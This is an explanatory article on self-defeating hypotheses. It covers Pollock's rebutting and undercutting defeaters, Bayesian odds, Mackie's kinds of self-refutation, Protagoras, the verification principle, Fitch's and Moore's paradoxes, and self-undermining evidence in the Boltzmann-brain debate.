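# Self-defeating hypotheses: positions whose own claims undermine the evidence for them

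## Hypotheses, evidence and the ways support can be lost

A hypothesis is self-defeating when its own claims give people a reason to reject it or to stop believing it. The idea belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and philosophers have called positions as different as scepticism about reasoning and theories in cosmology self-defeating. The term covers two faults. Some positions cannot be true, or nobody can assert them without making them false. Others could be true, but if they are, people should not trust the evidence that led them to those positions.

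Suppose a notice on the board in a block of flats reads "every notice on this board was written at random". A resident who knows nothing else about the board might at first believe it. But if the notice is true, its own words were random too, and random words are no evidence of how the notices were written. She has therefore lost her reason to believe it, though she has no new reason to think it false, since a random sentence can happen to be true. She should return to roughly the opinion she held before reading it, which for most boards is that people wrote the notices on purpose. If the caretaker later tells her that he draws the sentences out of a hat, she can believe him, because his word does not depend on the board.

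The sentence about the board is the hypothesis, a claim about how things are that may be true or false. Her evidence is whatever she has that bears on it, at first only the fact that a notice with those words hangs there. Justification is harder to define, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes it roughly as a strong connection between a belief and the truth, such as good grounds or a dependable way of forming beliefs. Credence is confidence expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and a conditional credence is confidence in one thing given another. Miller's *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist* gives the example of someone who thinks it unlikely that the street is wet, but likely given that it is raining. If this person learns for certain that it is raining, their new credence that the street is wet should equal their earlier credence that it is wet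 given rain. Bayesians, who treat rational confidence as a kind of probability, call this step conditionalization.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

New information can remove the justification for a belief. *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who believes a bowl contains sugar because it is labelled "sugar", then tastes the coffee and learns that it contains salt. The philosopher John Pollock, who worked out much of the theory of how this happens, starts in *Defeasible Reasoning* from the point that most good reasoning is not deductively valid. Nobody can rationally give up the conclusion of a valid deduction without also giving up a premise. But someone who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white may have to give up that conclusion after seeing a black swan in Australia, even though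 every earlier observation stands. Such reasoning is defeasible, and a defeater is whatever removes or reduces the justification it gave.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a belief false, as a black swan is for the belief that all swans are white. It need not be proof. In Pollock's story, an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and his report is a rebutting defeater even though ornithologists make mistakes.

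Pollock's best-known example, which also appears in *Justification and Defeat*, works differently. Something looks red to a person, which is ordinarily a good reason to believe that it is red. The person then learns that red lights are shining on it, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. The person loses the original reason but gains no reason to think that the thing is another colour, since red things look red under red light too. The information about the lights is an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the belief, but leaves open whether the belief is true. The person can no longer assume that the thing would not look red unless it were red. Matthew McGrath describes the contrast as one between defeaters that target the proposition itself and defeaters that target the link between the proposition and its ground.

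Rebutting and undercutting also behave differently when reasons conflict. Suppose Jones comes into a windowless room and reports that it is raining, and Smith, whom everyone trusts just as much, then reports that it is not. Each report is a reason against the other, and Pollock concludes that the people in the room should believe neither. Undercutting works in only one direction. If a reliable man called Simon says that Herbert is incompetent, that undermines Herbert's testimony about swans, but Herbert's testimony about swans is no reason to doubt Simon. So a belief can lose its support without any evidence against it, which makes it possible for a hypothesis to undermine the evidence for itself.

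Defeat also comes in degrees. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man hears a patter at the back window, sees drops on the glass and believes that it is raining. His wife walks in dry and says that the neighbour is spraying the house with a hose, but she has the look she gets when she is teasing him. His belief that it is raining loses some of its justification but not all of it.

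Scott Sturgeon objects to Pollock's account of undercutting. He argues that an undercutter has no effect by itself and works only in combination with beliefs about what one's belief is based on. On this view, learning about the red lights matters only to someone who also thinks that their belief is based on how the thing looks. In *Undercutting Defeat*, McGrath argues that Pollock is roughly right about beliefs that people infer from other beliefs, but that his account faces problems with beliefs that aren't inferred. People reach scientific and philosophical hypotheses mostly by inference, so if McGrath is right, Pollock's account should work for them.

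A defeater can itself be defeated. If the person carries the red-looking thing out into daylight and it still looks red, that observation is a defeater-defeater, and the belief that the thing is red is justified again. The person still believes, correctly, that the red lights are on, but the lights no longer give a reason to doubt the thing's color. The justification would also return if the lights turned out never to have been red, because the defeater itself would then be gone. Anyone defending a hypothesis against a charge of self-defeat is usually looking for one of these two kinds of discovery. Either kind has to come from a source that the original doubt does not cover, and daylight qualifies only because nobody has raised a doubt about it.

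Pollock also considers arguments that support a defeater for themselves, and the notice board fits his pattern. The resident reasons from the notice to the conclusion that every notice was written at random, and then to the conclusion that this one was, which undercuts her first step. If the conclusion is undefeated, so is the undercutter, which means the conclusion is defeated. If the conclusion is defeated, so is the undercutter, and nothing is left to block the first step, which means the conclusion is undefeated. Neither marking is consistent. Pollock's solution is to accept only what comes out undefeated on every consistent marking that covers as many of the steps as possible. The claim that the notice is there passes this test. What the notice states does not, because no such marking covers it. This result is hard to build into a formal theory, even though it sounds obvious. Default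 logic, a system popular in artificial intelligence research, has to accept both claims or reject both.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Pollock's categories give the kind of damage a defeater does, and probability theory can give the amount. The most convenient tool is Bayes' theorem stated in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that a horse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has a 7 in 12 chance. Writing H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, the theorem is:

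odds of H given E = odds of H × (probability of E if H is true ÷ probability of E if H is false)

The odds before the evidence are the prior odds, and the odds after it are the posterior odds. The probability of the evidence given the hypothesis is the likelihood, and the fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, evidence supports a hypothesis only when this ratio is above 1. The hypothesis must therefore predict the evidence better than its negation does.

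MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) works through an example of a screening test. Half a percent of people have a disease, so the prior odds of having it are 0.005 to 0.995, or 1 to 199. The test comes out positive for 99% of people who have the disease and 2% of those who do not. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.99 ÷ 0.02, or about 50, which makes the posterior odds about 1 to 4, a 20% chance of being ill. A positive result is strong evidence of the disease, but a person who tests positive is still probably healthy because the disease is so rare.

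The same figures show the difference between Pollock's two kinds of defeater. If the clinic finds out that its machine prints "positive" whatever sample goes in, a positive result is certain for both the sick and the healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds go back to 1 to 199. This is undercutting, which only cancels what the test had added. Suppose instead that the machine works, but a second test with the same error rates and independent errors comes out negative. A negative result has a probability of 0.01 for the sick and 0.98 for the healthy, so the odds drop by a factor of 98, to about 1 to 394. This is rebutting, and it leaves the person less likely to be ill than before any test. Similarly, the notice leaves the resident with exactly the odds she started with only if a random process would put up that sentence as often as a human author would.

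Pollock would have objected to this way of putting things, because he thought that justification does not behave like probability. His main argument concerns conclusions with many uncertain premises. A pollster interviews 100 people and is justified to degree 0.99 in believing that her record of each answer is correct. If degrees of justification multiply like probabilities, she is justified only to degree 0.37 in believing that all the records are correct, so she could not justifiably report her own results, which Pollock finds absurd. Some philosophers, including Henry Kyburg, accept that justified premises do not always add up to a justified conclusion. The dispute is serious, but it matters less here because a charge that a hypothesis undermines its own evidence usually depends on a single comparison of likelihoods. In simple cases like the red light, both approaches give the same result.

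### Self-refuting and self-undermining positions

Suppose a different notice goes up in the hallway, and it reads "there are no notices on this board". Pinning it up makes it false. A position is self-refuting when it is false if true, or when its proponent cannot assert or hold it without falsifying it. "All statements are false" fails through its content, since its truth would make it one more false statement. "I do not exist" has no contradiction inside it, but it takes an existing speaker to say it. (J. L. Mackie sorted self-refutation into finer types than these.)

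A self-undermining hypothesis is one that, if true, makes the evidence offered for it untrustworthy. The notice about random notices is a toy example. Wallace (2022), in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, applies the term to physical theories that, if true, would mean we are probably mistaken about the evidence that seems to support them. The paper uses Bayes' theorem to work out what follows. Such a theory does not contradict itself and might be true.

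Philosophers have confused these faults. Bardon, in *Performative Transcendental Arguments*, notes that Hugo Meynell included the sentence "I never have good reason for the statements I make" in a list of self-destructive claims, which Meynell took to be false for that reason. Bardon points out that the sentence might be true. Someone who never has good reason for anything could say it and be correct, though they would have no right to say it. Bardon calls claims of this kind self-stultifying and distinguishes them from self-falsifying ones. Showing that a position refutes itself shows that it is false, or at least false whenever anyone asserts it, whereas showing that it undermines itself shows that a certain body of evidence gives no reason to believe it. Self-undermining can also be milder than Bardon's self-stultification, in which the claim rules out warrant for itself from any source.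 Other sources may still be available to someone whose evidence is undermined, as the resident could still learn the truth about the board from the caretaker.

Ordinary self-doubt is closely related to self-undermining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of someone who looks into the distance and announces, "There is a cat in the distance and I am severely near-sighted". Both halves can be true, and the same words about somebody else would be unremarkable, but the second half takes away the speaker's grounds for the first. In another of its examples, a doctor has just diagnosed an embolism when a colleague points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. The diagnosis may be correct, but she should be less sure of it and check her work. The doubt comes from outside the diagnosis, because a patient's embolism does not imply that the doctor is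 tired. If she had instead examined herself and diagnosed a condition that wrecks clinical judgement, the diagnosis would undermine itself, because it would give her reason to distrust the judgement that produced it.

Both faults differ from the fault in a self-defeating prophecy, which is a prediction that turns out false because someone made it. For example, a forecast of traffic jams on the coast road may prevent them by sending every driver inland. The forecaster may have had excellent evidence, and the forecast was neither contradictory nor impossible to assert.

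They also differ from the practical self-defeat that Parfit (1984) made famous in *Reasons and Persons*. Practical self-defeat concerns aims, and it can affect a theory even if its claims are consistent and its supporting arguments are sound. Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating for an individual when trying to achieve the aims it sets makes that person achieve them less well on the whole. His main case is the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person the aim that their own life go as well as possible. In his example, a writer named Kate cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. She would be happier if she worked less, but she would work less only if she cared less about the books, and then the work would bore her, which would be worse. So if happiness is what makes a life go well, she does better by being someone who sometimes acts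 against her own interests. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, sets out the rest of Parfit's scheme, in which self-defeat is direct when it comes from doing what the theory recommends, and collective when everyone's aims suffer because everyone follows the theory.

Parfit denies that a case like Kate's refutes the Self-interest Theory. By the theory's own standard, Kate should keep whatever disposition makes her life go best, even if it leads her to do things that are irrational according to the theory. His similar defence of some moral theories is more contentious. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) argues that indirect self-defeat is a real problem for a moral theory, and that Parfit tries to avoid it by shifting attention from choosing actions to choosing dispositions.

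## Positions that contradict themselves

Most later writers on self-refutation start from the logical analysis J. L. Mackie published in 1964, which Castagnoli, in *«Everything is True», «Everything is False»*, judged the best available more than forty years after it appeared. Mackie studied operators, which are phrases such as "John believes that", "I am writing that" or "it is true that" that form a new sentence when placed before an existing one. For each operator there is a claim that it applies to nothing, such as "John believes nothing", "I am writing nothing" or "nothing is true". Mackie worked out what happens when someone applies the operator to that claim. He found that some of these claims are impossible, while others fail only when put forward in a particular way.

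### Mackie's types of self-refutation

Pragmatic self-refutation is the mildest type. Suppose someone writes "I am writing nothing". The sentence is false because they are writing it. The same reasoning works for any operator, but it proves little about truth, since only the act of writing makes the sentence false. A person who is not writing can say the same thing aloud and be right. Brandon (1982), in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*, gives the similar example of shouting "I'm not shouting".

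Absolute self-refutation does not depend on how anyone presents the claim, and it comes in two varieties. One involves operators such as "John knows that", which produce a true statement only when applied to a true one. "John knows that grass is green" entails that grass is green, whereas "John believes that his wife is unfaithful" does not entail that she is. Now suppose John knows that he knows nothing. Since what he knows must be true, he knows nothing. But he also knows something, namely that he knows nothing. The supposition contradicts itself, so John cannot know that he knows nothing. He could still know nothing, as a newborn baby might. Castagnoli would rather call this plain self-contradiction, since one proposition entails both halves of a contradiction, and thinks that Mackie comes close to agreeing.

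The other variety involves operators that people can put in front of any truth. If grass is green, then it is true that grass is green. ("John knows that" does not work this way, since there are truths John has never heard of.) This gives Mackie's proof against "nothing is true":

1. Suppose that nothing is true.
2. Then it is true that nothing is true.
3. So something is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if nothing is true, then something is true.
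5. Therefore something is true.

The last step relies on *consequentia mirabilis* ("the marvellous consequence"), the rule that if p implies not-p, then p is false. In symbols, this is (p → ¬p) → ¬p. The rule holds because supposing p would then give both p and not-p, which is impossible. If the proof works, "nothing is true" is false whether or not anyone asserts it.

Mackie's last type, operational self-refutation, arises because anyone who seriously asserts a sentence is also committed to the claim that they are asserting it. So a person who asserts "I assert nothing" is committed to "I assert that I assert nothing", which implies that they assert something. Nobody can coherently assert both that they assert something and that they assert nothing. Saying the sentence aloud instead of writing it doesn't help, because any serious way of putting it forward counts as asserting it. Yet the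 claim is true of anyone who is asleep. Brandon makes the same point about Descartes, who could never coherently think that he was not thinking, although he is dead and so is not thinking now.

Claims without any operator, such as "I do not exist", can fail in the same way. Smith, in *Two Recent Self-Referential Arguments*, considers someone who holds that nothing exists. That person's own existence refutes the claim, but it does not show that something had to exist. Smith thinks only a successful proof that God must exist would show that. Philosophers have also accused eliminative materialism, the view that there are no mental states such as beliefs, of refuting itself.

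### What the proofs establish

Some philosophers have tried to draw stronger conclusions from operational self-refutation than Mackie did. The legal philosopher John Finnis used Mackie's analysis to argue that nobody can coherently deny that truth is worth pursuing. He argued that anyone who asserts something treats it as worth saying because it is true, so a person who asserts that truth is not worth pursuing already values truth. Finnis also held that an operationally self-refuting proposition is inevitably false. Brandon replies that asserting such a proposition makes it false, but that it may be true when its subject says nothing.

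Brandon's other objection is more damaging. "Truth is worth pursuing" could mean that some truths are worth knowing or that all of them are. Asserting something may commit a person to caring whether it is true, but not to caring about the truth on every other subject. Finnis needs the claim about all truths but proves at most the claim about some, which Brandon says nobody had denied in practice.

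J. M. Boyle held that self-refutation arguments can establish conclusions in metaphysics. Coady (2025), in *Mackie and Boyle on Self-Refutation*, sides with Mackie against him, because a statement can be false every time anyone makes it without expressing a necessarily false proposition. Coady adds that the arguments still matter in debate if they show that an opponent cannot coherently or rationally assert a view. *Pragmatic Reflexivity In Self-defeating And Self-justifying Expressions* (2006) identifies a premise that people usually leave out when they move from "asserting this is self-defeating" to a conclusion about the world, namely that the first entails the second. This entailment is a matter of logic when the fault lies in the content alone, but it has to be argued for when the fault comes from the act of asserting.

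Even Mackie's proof that something is true has critics. Castagnoli points out that step 2 assumes that whenever things are a certain way, there is a truth to that effect, which is exactly what a person who thinks that nothing is true would reject. On this view the proof depends mostly on this assumption, so it is misleading to say that the thesis refutes itself. Castagnoli also borrows a thought from the medieval logician John Buridan, who took propositions to be actual spoken or written sentences. God could have destroyed all the true ones, and then no proposition would be true, even though the sentence "no proposition is true" could never itself be true.

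How much this matters depends on what propositions are. If they are contents that exist whether or not anyone expresses them, nobody could destroy them, and step 2 becomes hard to reject. Someone who rejected it would have to hold that grass could be green even if it weren't true that grass is green, and it would no longer be clear what they meant by "true". Castagnoli accepts that there is often no sharp distinction between begging the question against an opponent and refusing to let the opponent change the subject.

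### Protagoras and Plato's *Theaetetus*

According to Castagnoli, ancient philosophers mostly used self-refutation to beat someone in an argument. The *Dissoi Logoi*, an anonymous Greek collection of arguments for and against various theses, contains an example. Someone claims that every statement is both true and false, and an opponent asks which of the two this claim is. If the speaker answers "false", they have given up the claim. If they answer "true", they must add that it is also false, like every other statement. Either answer is embarrassing, but neither proves that the thesis is false, because saying something doesn't make it so.

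In Plato's *Euthydemus*, the sophist Dionysodorus maintains that it is impossible to contradict anyone, because nobody can say anything false. He then finds fault with something Socrates has said. Socrates asks whether he made a mistake. If he did not, the criticism is pointless, and if he did, mistakes are possible. Castagnoli thinks Dionysodorus was bound to contradict himself, because any defence of the thesis against an objection is an attempt to contradict the objector. He could have avoided this by stating the thesis and then keeping silent. In an ancient anecdote with the same point, Antisthenes invites Plato to a reading of his work on the impossibility of contradicting, and Plato asks how he can write on that subject.

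The most famous ancient charge of self-refutation is against Protagoras, a sophist of the fifth century BCE who wrote that man is the measure of all things. In the *Theaetetus*, Plato takes this to mean that things are for each person as they appear to that person. If a wind feels cold to one person and not to another, it is cold for the one and not for the other. The doctrine starts with perception but grows during the dialogue to cover every belief, including beliefs about the doctrine itself. Socrates then argues roughly as follows:

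1. Protagoras holds that every belief is true.
2. His opponents believe that his doctrine is false.
3. So Protagoras must grant that their belief is true.
4. So he must grant that his doctrine is false.

Erginel (2009), in *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus*, agrees that this reasoning is valid and that "every belief is true" refutes itself as long as somebody disbelieves it. Unlike Mackie's proof that something is true, this refutation depends on an outside fact, namely that somebody disbelieves the claim. Castagnoli suggests that this is why Mackie's scheme has no place for "everything is true".

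But Protagoras held only that every belief is true for the person who has it. His opponents' belief that the doctrine is false therefore shows only that it is false for them, and it can still be true for Protagoras. Gregory Vlastos complained that Plato includes "for him" or "for them" almost every time he reports the doctrine, to the point of tedium, but leaves the words out when he argues against it. Vlastos took this to be an oversight that spoils the argument.

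Gail Fine's solution is that Plato's Protagoras was not a relativist about truth. On her reading, he thought that all beliefs are true without qualification, and that they do not conflict because each person's beliefs are about private objects, such as the wind as it is for that person at that moment. The short version of the argument would then be fair. MacFarlane (2024), in *Pinning Down Plato's Protagoras*, replies that the problem remains. If you and I feel different winds, we may equally have different doctrines in mind, and Protagoras could say that his opponents are rejecting a different doctrine from his. MacFarlane concludes that every interpreter has to explain why Plato's Protagoras does not use his usual defence here.

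Myles Burnyeat defended Plato in 1976, partly by arguing that it is hard to believe Plato left out the crucial words by oversight. Plato states the doctrine carefully just before the argument, and he has the young Theaetetus hand over to Theodorus, a mathematician and friend of Protagoras, so that the doctrine will get a more rigorous hearing. Dropping the words after all that would be "perverse dishonesty", a charge Burnyeat thought no one should make lightly against Plato.

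The rest of Burnyeat's defence is that the argument works with the words put back. He takes "true for Socrates" to mean true in Socrates' own world. The doctrine then implies that everyone lives in a world where believing something is enough to make it so. Socrates believes that this is false, and in particular that his own beliefs can be mistaken. According to the doctrine, this belief must hold in Socrates' world. But a world in which Socrates can be mistaken is not the kind of world that the doctrine gives him. In a passage that Chappell quotes in *Reading the περιτροπή* (2006), Burnyeat concludes that Protagoras has to admit that nobody lives in such a world, although he claims that everybody does. (*Peritropē*, the Greek word in Chappell's title, means a turning round, and is the ancient name for this kind of refutation.)

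Protagoras could answer this too, by saying that it is true for him that the doctrine is false for Socrates. This describes Socrates' world from inside Protagoras' own and does not commit Protagoras to anything Socrates believes. Burnyeat rules this reply out as incoherent. Castagnoli objects that if Protagoras may not nest one world inside another, any disagreement he notices will refute him. If he thinks Socrates is pale and knows that Socrates thinks himself tanned, he would have to say that Socrates is both pale and tanned. The restriction would make refuting Protagoras suspiciously easy, and Plato never mentions it.

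Castagnoli reads the passage as an exchange that Protagoras loses. Protagoras concedes to his opponents that the doctrine is false for them. They refuse the concession, because they think that the doctrine is simply false. His doctrine requires him to accept this belief too, but if he accepts it only as true for them, he seems to be repeating the concession they refused, which contradicts them while pretending to agree. So he has to drop the "for them" and admit that they are right. This reading depends partly on one Greek word, which some manuscripts give as "for themselves" and another as "themselves". On this reading too, Protagoras has to make an admission, but the argument does not prove that he was wrong. Socrates remarks soon afterwards that if Protagoras could stick his head up from the underworld, he would probably accuse him and Theodorus of talking nonsense.

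The relativist version of the doctrine therefore seems consistent, but its consequences are hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* (2020) points out that if everyone is already right about their own world, people have nothing to discuss with one another, and Protagoras, who taught for a living, has nothing to teach. Erginel thinks this kind of problem is decisive, and argues that relativism about truth either refutes itself or breaks the conditions of rational discussion in some other way.

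### The verification principle

The logical positivists, a movement centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, wanted to remove metaphysics from philosophy. Their main tool was the verification principle, which says that a sentence is meaningful only if it is analytic or observation can verify it. An analytic sentence, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true or false because of what its words mean. "There is milk in the fridge" passes the test because anyone can look, but "Reality is ultimately one" fails because no observation would settle it.

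The principle is itself a sentence, so it has to pass its own test. It does not look analytic, because someone who thinks that an unverifiable sentence has meaning does not seem to have misunderstood the word "meaning" in the way that someone who talks about a married bachelor has misunderstood "bachelor". Observation does not seem to verify the principle either. A survey of which sentences people treat as meaningful would count against it, since people discuss unverifiable things all the time. So if the principle is true, it is meaningless, and a meaningless sentence is not true. By the same rule that Mackie used, the principle is therefore not true. Smith calls it perhaps the best-known example of a position that fails through its content, and says that there are very few others.

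The usual reply is that the verification principle was never meant as a statement of fact. Rudolf Carnap preferred to present such empiricist principles as proposals about what sort of language to use, and A. J. Ayer described the verification principle as a definition. A proposal, such as "let's meet at six", is neither true nor false, so a proposal to call only certain sentences meaningful cannot be false if true.

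Treating the verification principle as a proposal answers the charge of self-refutation, but it weakens the positivists' case against metaphysics. A metaphysician who is told that her sentences are meaningless has a challenge to answer, but she can simply decline a proposal to call them meaningless. The positivists then have to show that their proposal is useful, perhaps because it separates questions that evidence can settle from questions that it cannot. It may well be useful in that way, but she could accept this and still believe that her sentences mean something.

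### Truths that nobody can know or coherently believe

Some sentences can be true even though nobody could ever know them. For example, the sentence "this oak has an even number of leaves, and nobody knows that it does" is true if the number is even and nobody has counted. Suppose that somebody knows this sentence. Knowing that two things are both true means knowing each of them, so this person knows that the number is even and also knows that nobody knows this. But only true things can be known, so nobody knows that the number is even. This contradicts the person's knowing that it is even, so nobody can know the sentence.

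Counting the leaves would not help, because whoever counted them would learn that the number is even, and that would make the second half of the sentence false. If we add a matching sentence about an odd number of leaves, we can know that one of the two sentences is true as long as nobody counts, but we can never know which.

Frederic Fitch published a general result of this kind in 1963, and credited the proof to an anonymous referee whom a historian later identified as the logician Alonzo Church. If there is any truth p that nobody knows, then "p, and nobody knows that p" is a truth that nobody can know. So if every truth is knowable, every truth is already known. This is awkward for philosophers such as Michael Dummett, who tied truth to the possibility of knowing it and so seem committed to saying that people already know every truth.

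Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, tries to rescue the view that all truths are knowable by restricting what counts as a proposition. Fan treats propositions as things people can grasp, and argues that combining two graspable propositions does not always produce a graspable one. "Every truth is knowable" then no longer automatically covers "p, and nobody knows that p", so the proof stops at that step. The restriction protects the general principle, but it does not make the sentence about the oak knowable. It also seems strained in that case, because most people will have understood the sentence easily.

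A similar argument applies to belief. G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences like "it is raining, but I do not believe that it is". Someone who believed this would believe that it is raining and also believe that they do not believe it. Beliefs can be false, so the argument cannot rely on the step from knowledge to truth. Fan notes that it can instead use the principle that anyone who believes that they do not believe something really does not believe it. This principle holds for people whose beliefs are consistent and who are aware of what they believe, so they could not believe Moore's sentence. Real people are sometimes confused enough to believe it, so the argument shows only that nobody can believe it coherently.

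Moore's sentence "it is raining, but I do not believe that it is" is often true. It is true of anyone who has not noticed the rain, and a friend who has just come in can say so about them. A liar could even say it of himself and be right, if it was raining and he thought it was dry. *Pragmatic Reflexivity* compares Moore's sentence with "it is raining, but I do not assert that it is", which is made false by being asserted, whatever the speaker believes.

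## Hypotheses that undermine their own evidence

A hypothesis can be consistent and easy to assert, and still seem impossible to believe for long. Suppose a survey team once measured the magnetic field at a hut on a hill and left the result there on magnetic tape. Years later a geologist plays the tape, and the reading is what she would expect if a large body of strongly magnetic ore lay under the hut. She concludes that the ore is there. But ore that magnetic would almost certainly have scrambled the tape, so she can no longer trust the reading, and she drops the hypothesis. She then has no reason to think the tape was damaged, so its reading is again evidence of ore.

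With H for the hypothesis and D for the evidence, her reasoning goes round like this:

1. D supports H, so she accepts H.
2. If H is true, D is untrustworthy.
3. D was her only reason for accepting H, so she drops H.
4. Without H, D looks trustworthy again, which takes her back to step 1.

No settled attitude toward such a hypothesis seems reasonable. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, compares holding on to it to being confident that it is 8:17 because a clock shows 8:17, even after learning that the clock displays random times. Giving up H seems no better, because it leaves no reason to distrust D. The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), calls theories that cause this problem cognitively unstable.

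The loop arises because the geologist treats D as settled while revising H, then treats H as settled while revising D. If she has credences, she can consider both at once. She estimates how probable this reading is if the ore is there, allowing for the chance that the ore has scrambled the tape, and how probable it is if there is no ore. She then uses Bayes' theorem to update her odds on H by the ratio of those two probabilities. Her doubts about H at step 3 come from this calculation, not from a new observation, so they give her no reason to repeat it. In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017), Don Page argues against Carroll that conventional Bayesian reasoning of this kind is enough to deal with cognitively unstable theories.

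### Primary and proximal evidence

People tend to put the wrong evidence into the calculation. Wallace distinguishes primary evidence, which bears directly on a theory, from proximal evidence, which is our evidence for the primary evidence and consists largely of records and testimony. The geologist's primary evidence is the field strength the team measured, and her proximal evidence is the number on the tape. Most people who accept a scientific theory are in her position, since they did not do the experiments themselves. *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain* (Dogramaci and Schoenfield 2024) describes their proximal evidence as what journals and textbooks report, or what they remember of those reports.

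The distinction between a fact and the record of it usually makes no practical difference. If the records are reliable under every competing theory, each theory makes the record about as probable as the fact, and scientists can reason as if they had observed the fact themselves. A self-undermining theory differs from its rivals on the reliability of the records as well as on the facts, so scientists have to compare the probabilities that each theory gives to the records instead.

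Memories are records too, and they cause a technical problem for conditionalization. *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains* (Elga 2024) adapts an example by Frank Arntzenius in which two routes lead to the city of Shangri-La. When people who took route A enter the city, their memory of the journey is replaced by a false memory of route B. An acolyte who knows this tosses a fair coin to choose her route and takes route B. Just before she enters, she is certain of her route, but once inside she should be only 50% confident that she took route B, because she would have the same memory either way. Ordinary conditionalization cannot produce this change, since it can never lower a credence of 1. Elga proposes that she "bracket" the memory, which means asking how probable each route is given that she has a memory of route B, without assuming that the memory is accurate. She would be certain to have that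 memory whichever route she took, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her credence in each route should be 50%, as the coin toss implies.

### The scrambled tape

Let K be the hypothesis that there is no ore, and suppose that H and K are the only possibilities. The tape stores a number from 000 to 999, and it reads 417. The probability of measuring 417 is 0.9 under H and 0.05 under K. If the geologist compared these figures, she would conclude that the tape favours H by 18 to 1.

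But these are probabilities of the measurement. If K is true the tape is reliable, so it reads 417 exactly when the team measured 417, and the probability of the reading is also 0.05. If H is true, there is a 0.99 chance that the ore has scrambled the tape, and a scrambled tape is equally likely to show any of the 1,000 numbers. The reading could then have come from an intact tape or a scrambled one:

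probability of the reading if H is true = (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.99 × 0.001) = 0.00999, or about 0.01

The reading therefore favours K by 5 to 1. If the geologist started with even odds, she should now give the ore a probability of about 17%. This is worse for H than ordinary undercutting, which would have left her at even odds.

The same figures show what is wrong with step 4 of the loop. After the calculation, the geologist does trust the tape, because the chance that it is scrambled is now less than 2%. But tapes survive 100 times as often without the ore as with it, so an intact tape is 100 to 1 evidence against H, while the measurement of 417 is only 18 to 1 evidence in favour. She can trust the tape, believe the team measured 417, and still think there is probably no ore.

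The result changes if a scrambled tape has fewer things it could show. Suppose that the team only graded the field from 0 to 9, that the tape reads 4, and that H and K give this grade the same probabilities as before, 0.9 and 0.05. A scrambled tape now shows a 4 one time in ten:

probability of the reading if H is true = (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.99 × 0.1) = 0.108

This time the reading favours H by about 2 to 1. Starting from even odds, the geologist should think it 68% likely that there is ore and 63% likely that the tape is scrambled. It is strange but consistent for her to believe there is ore because of a reading that probably doesn't record any measurement. Most of the support for H comes from the fact that a scrambled tape shows a 4 twice as often as an intact tape would if there were no ore. The team probably did grade the field 4, because H makes that grade likely even if the tape was later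 scrambled.

Sometimes the evidence still supports H. In a version of the three-digit tape example where the ore would scramble only nine tapes in ten, the reading of 417 has a probability of about 0.091 if H is true, and it favours H by nearly 2 to 1. Although H makes scrambling likely, the reading lowers the probability that this tape is scrambled from 45% before she plays it to less than 1% afterwards, because scrambled tapes hardly ever show 417. Dogramaci and Schoenfield point out that evidence can support one claim, and that claim can support another, without the evidence supporting the second claim. On a roulette wheel, learning that the ball landed on 1 or 2 makes it more likely that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 makes it more likely that it landed on 3 or 4. But if it landed on 1 or 2, it can't have landed on 3 or 4.

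### Wallace's proof and its assumptions

Wallace gives a general proof that certain self-undermining theories get no support from their apparent evidence. As Dogramaci and Schoenfield explain, the proof assumes that our records are probably reliable given that we have them, but probably unreliable if we also assume the theory is true. It follows that the theory is improbable given the records.

Suppose someone who has read the records is 98% sure they are reliable, but thinks that if the theory is true, there is a 90% chance they are unreliable. Her credence that the theory is true and the records are unreliable is then 0.9 times her credence in the theory. That product can't exceed the 2% credence she gives to the records being unreliable, so her credence in the theory can be at most 0.02 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.2%.

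If the ore scrambles tapes 99% of the time, the three-digit tape fails the first assumption, because a reading of 417 is probably genuine even if the ore is there, and the one-digit tape fails the second. If the ore scrambled all but one tape in 10,000, the three-digit tape would meet both assumptions, and the geologist's credence that the ore is there would fall from 50% to about 2%.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield find the proof insightful but mention two limits. A sceptic who thinks that the records should make us doubt our reliability will reject the second assumption. And some evidence does not divide into a record and a recorded fact. Their example is someone who looks and sees a universe full of brains that formed by chance. The evidence is that the universe appears to be full of such brains, and the theory is that it is, so it is unclear what further claim about reliability the proof could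 use.

Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, raises a more serious objection to the support for the second assumption. Wallace infers the assumption from the idea that sceptical scenarios, such as one in which the records are wholly misleading, should have low prior probabilities. Pittard replies that this does not follow, because a low prior means only that the combination of our having these records and their being misleading is improbable. If we were very unlikely to have these records at all, they may still be more likely than not to be misleading now that we have them.

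In Pittard's illustration, someone collects 100 coins from places such as a dry cleaner, public fountains and under the couch cushions, then walks into the woods and tosses each coin once. All of them land tails. If the coins are fair, the probability of this is about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. Suppose the person had thought beforehand that the odds against being in a very realistic dream were a trillion to one, and that all the coins would land tails in only one such dream in a million. The dream would still be about a trillion times more probable than luck. Pittard thinks other explanations, such as an extremely skilful trickster, may be even more far-fetched.

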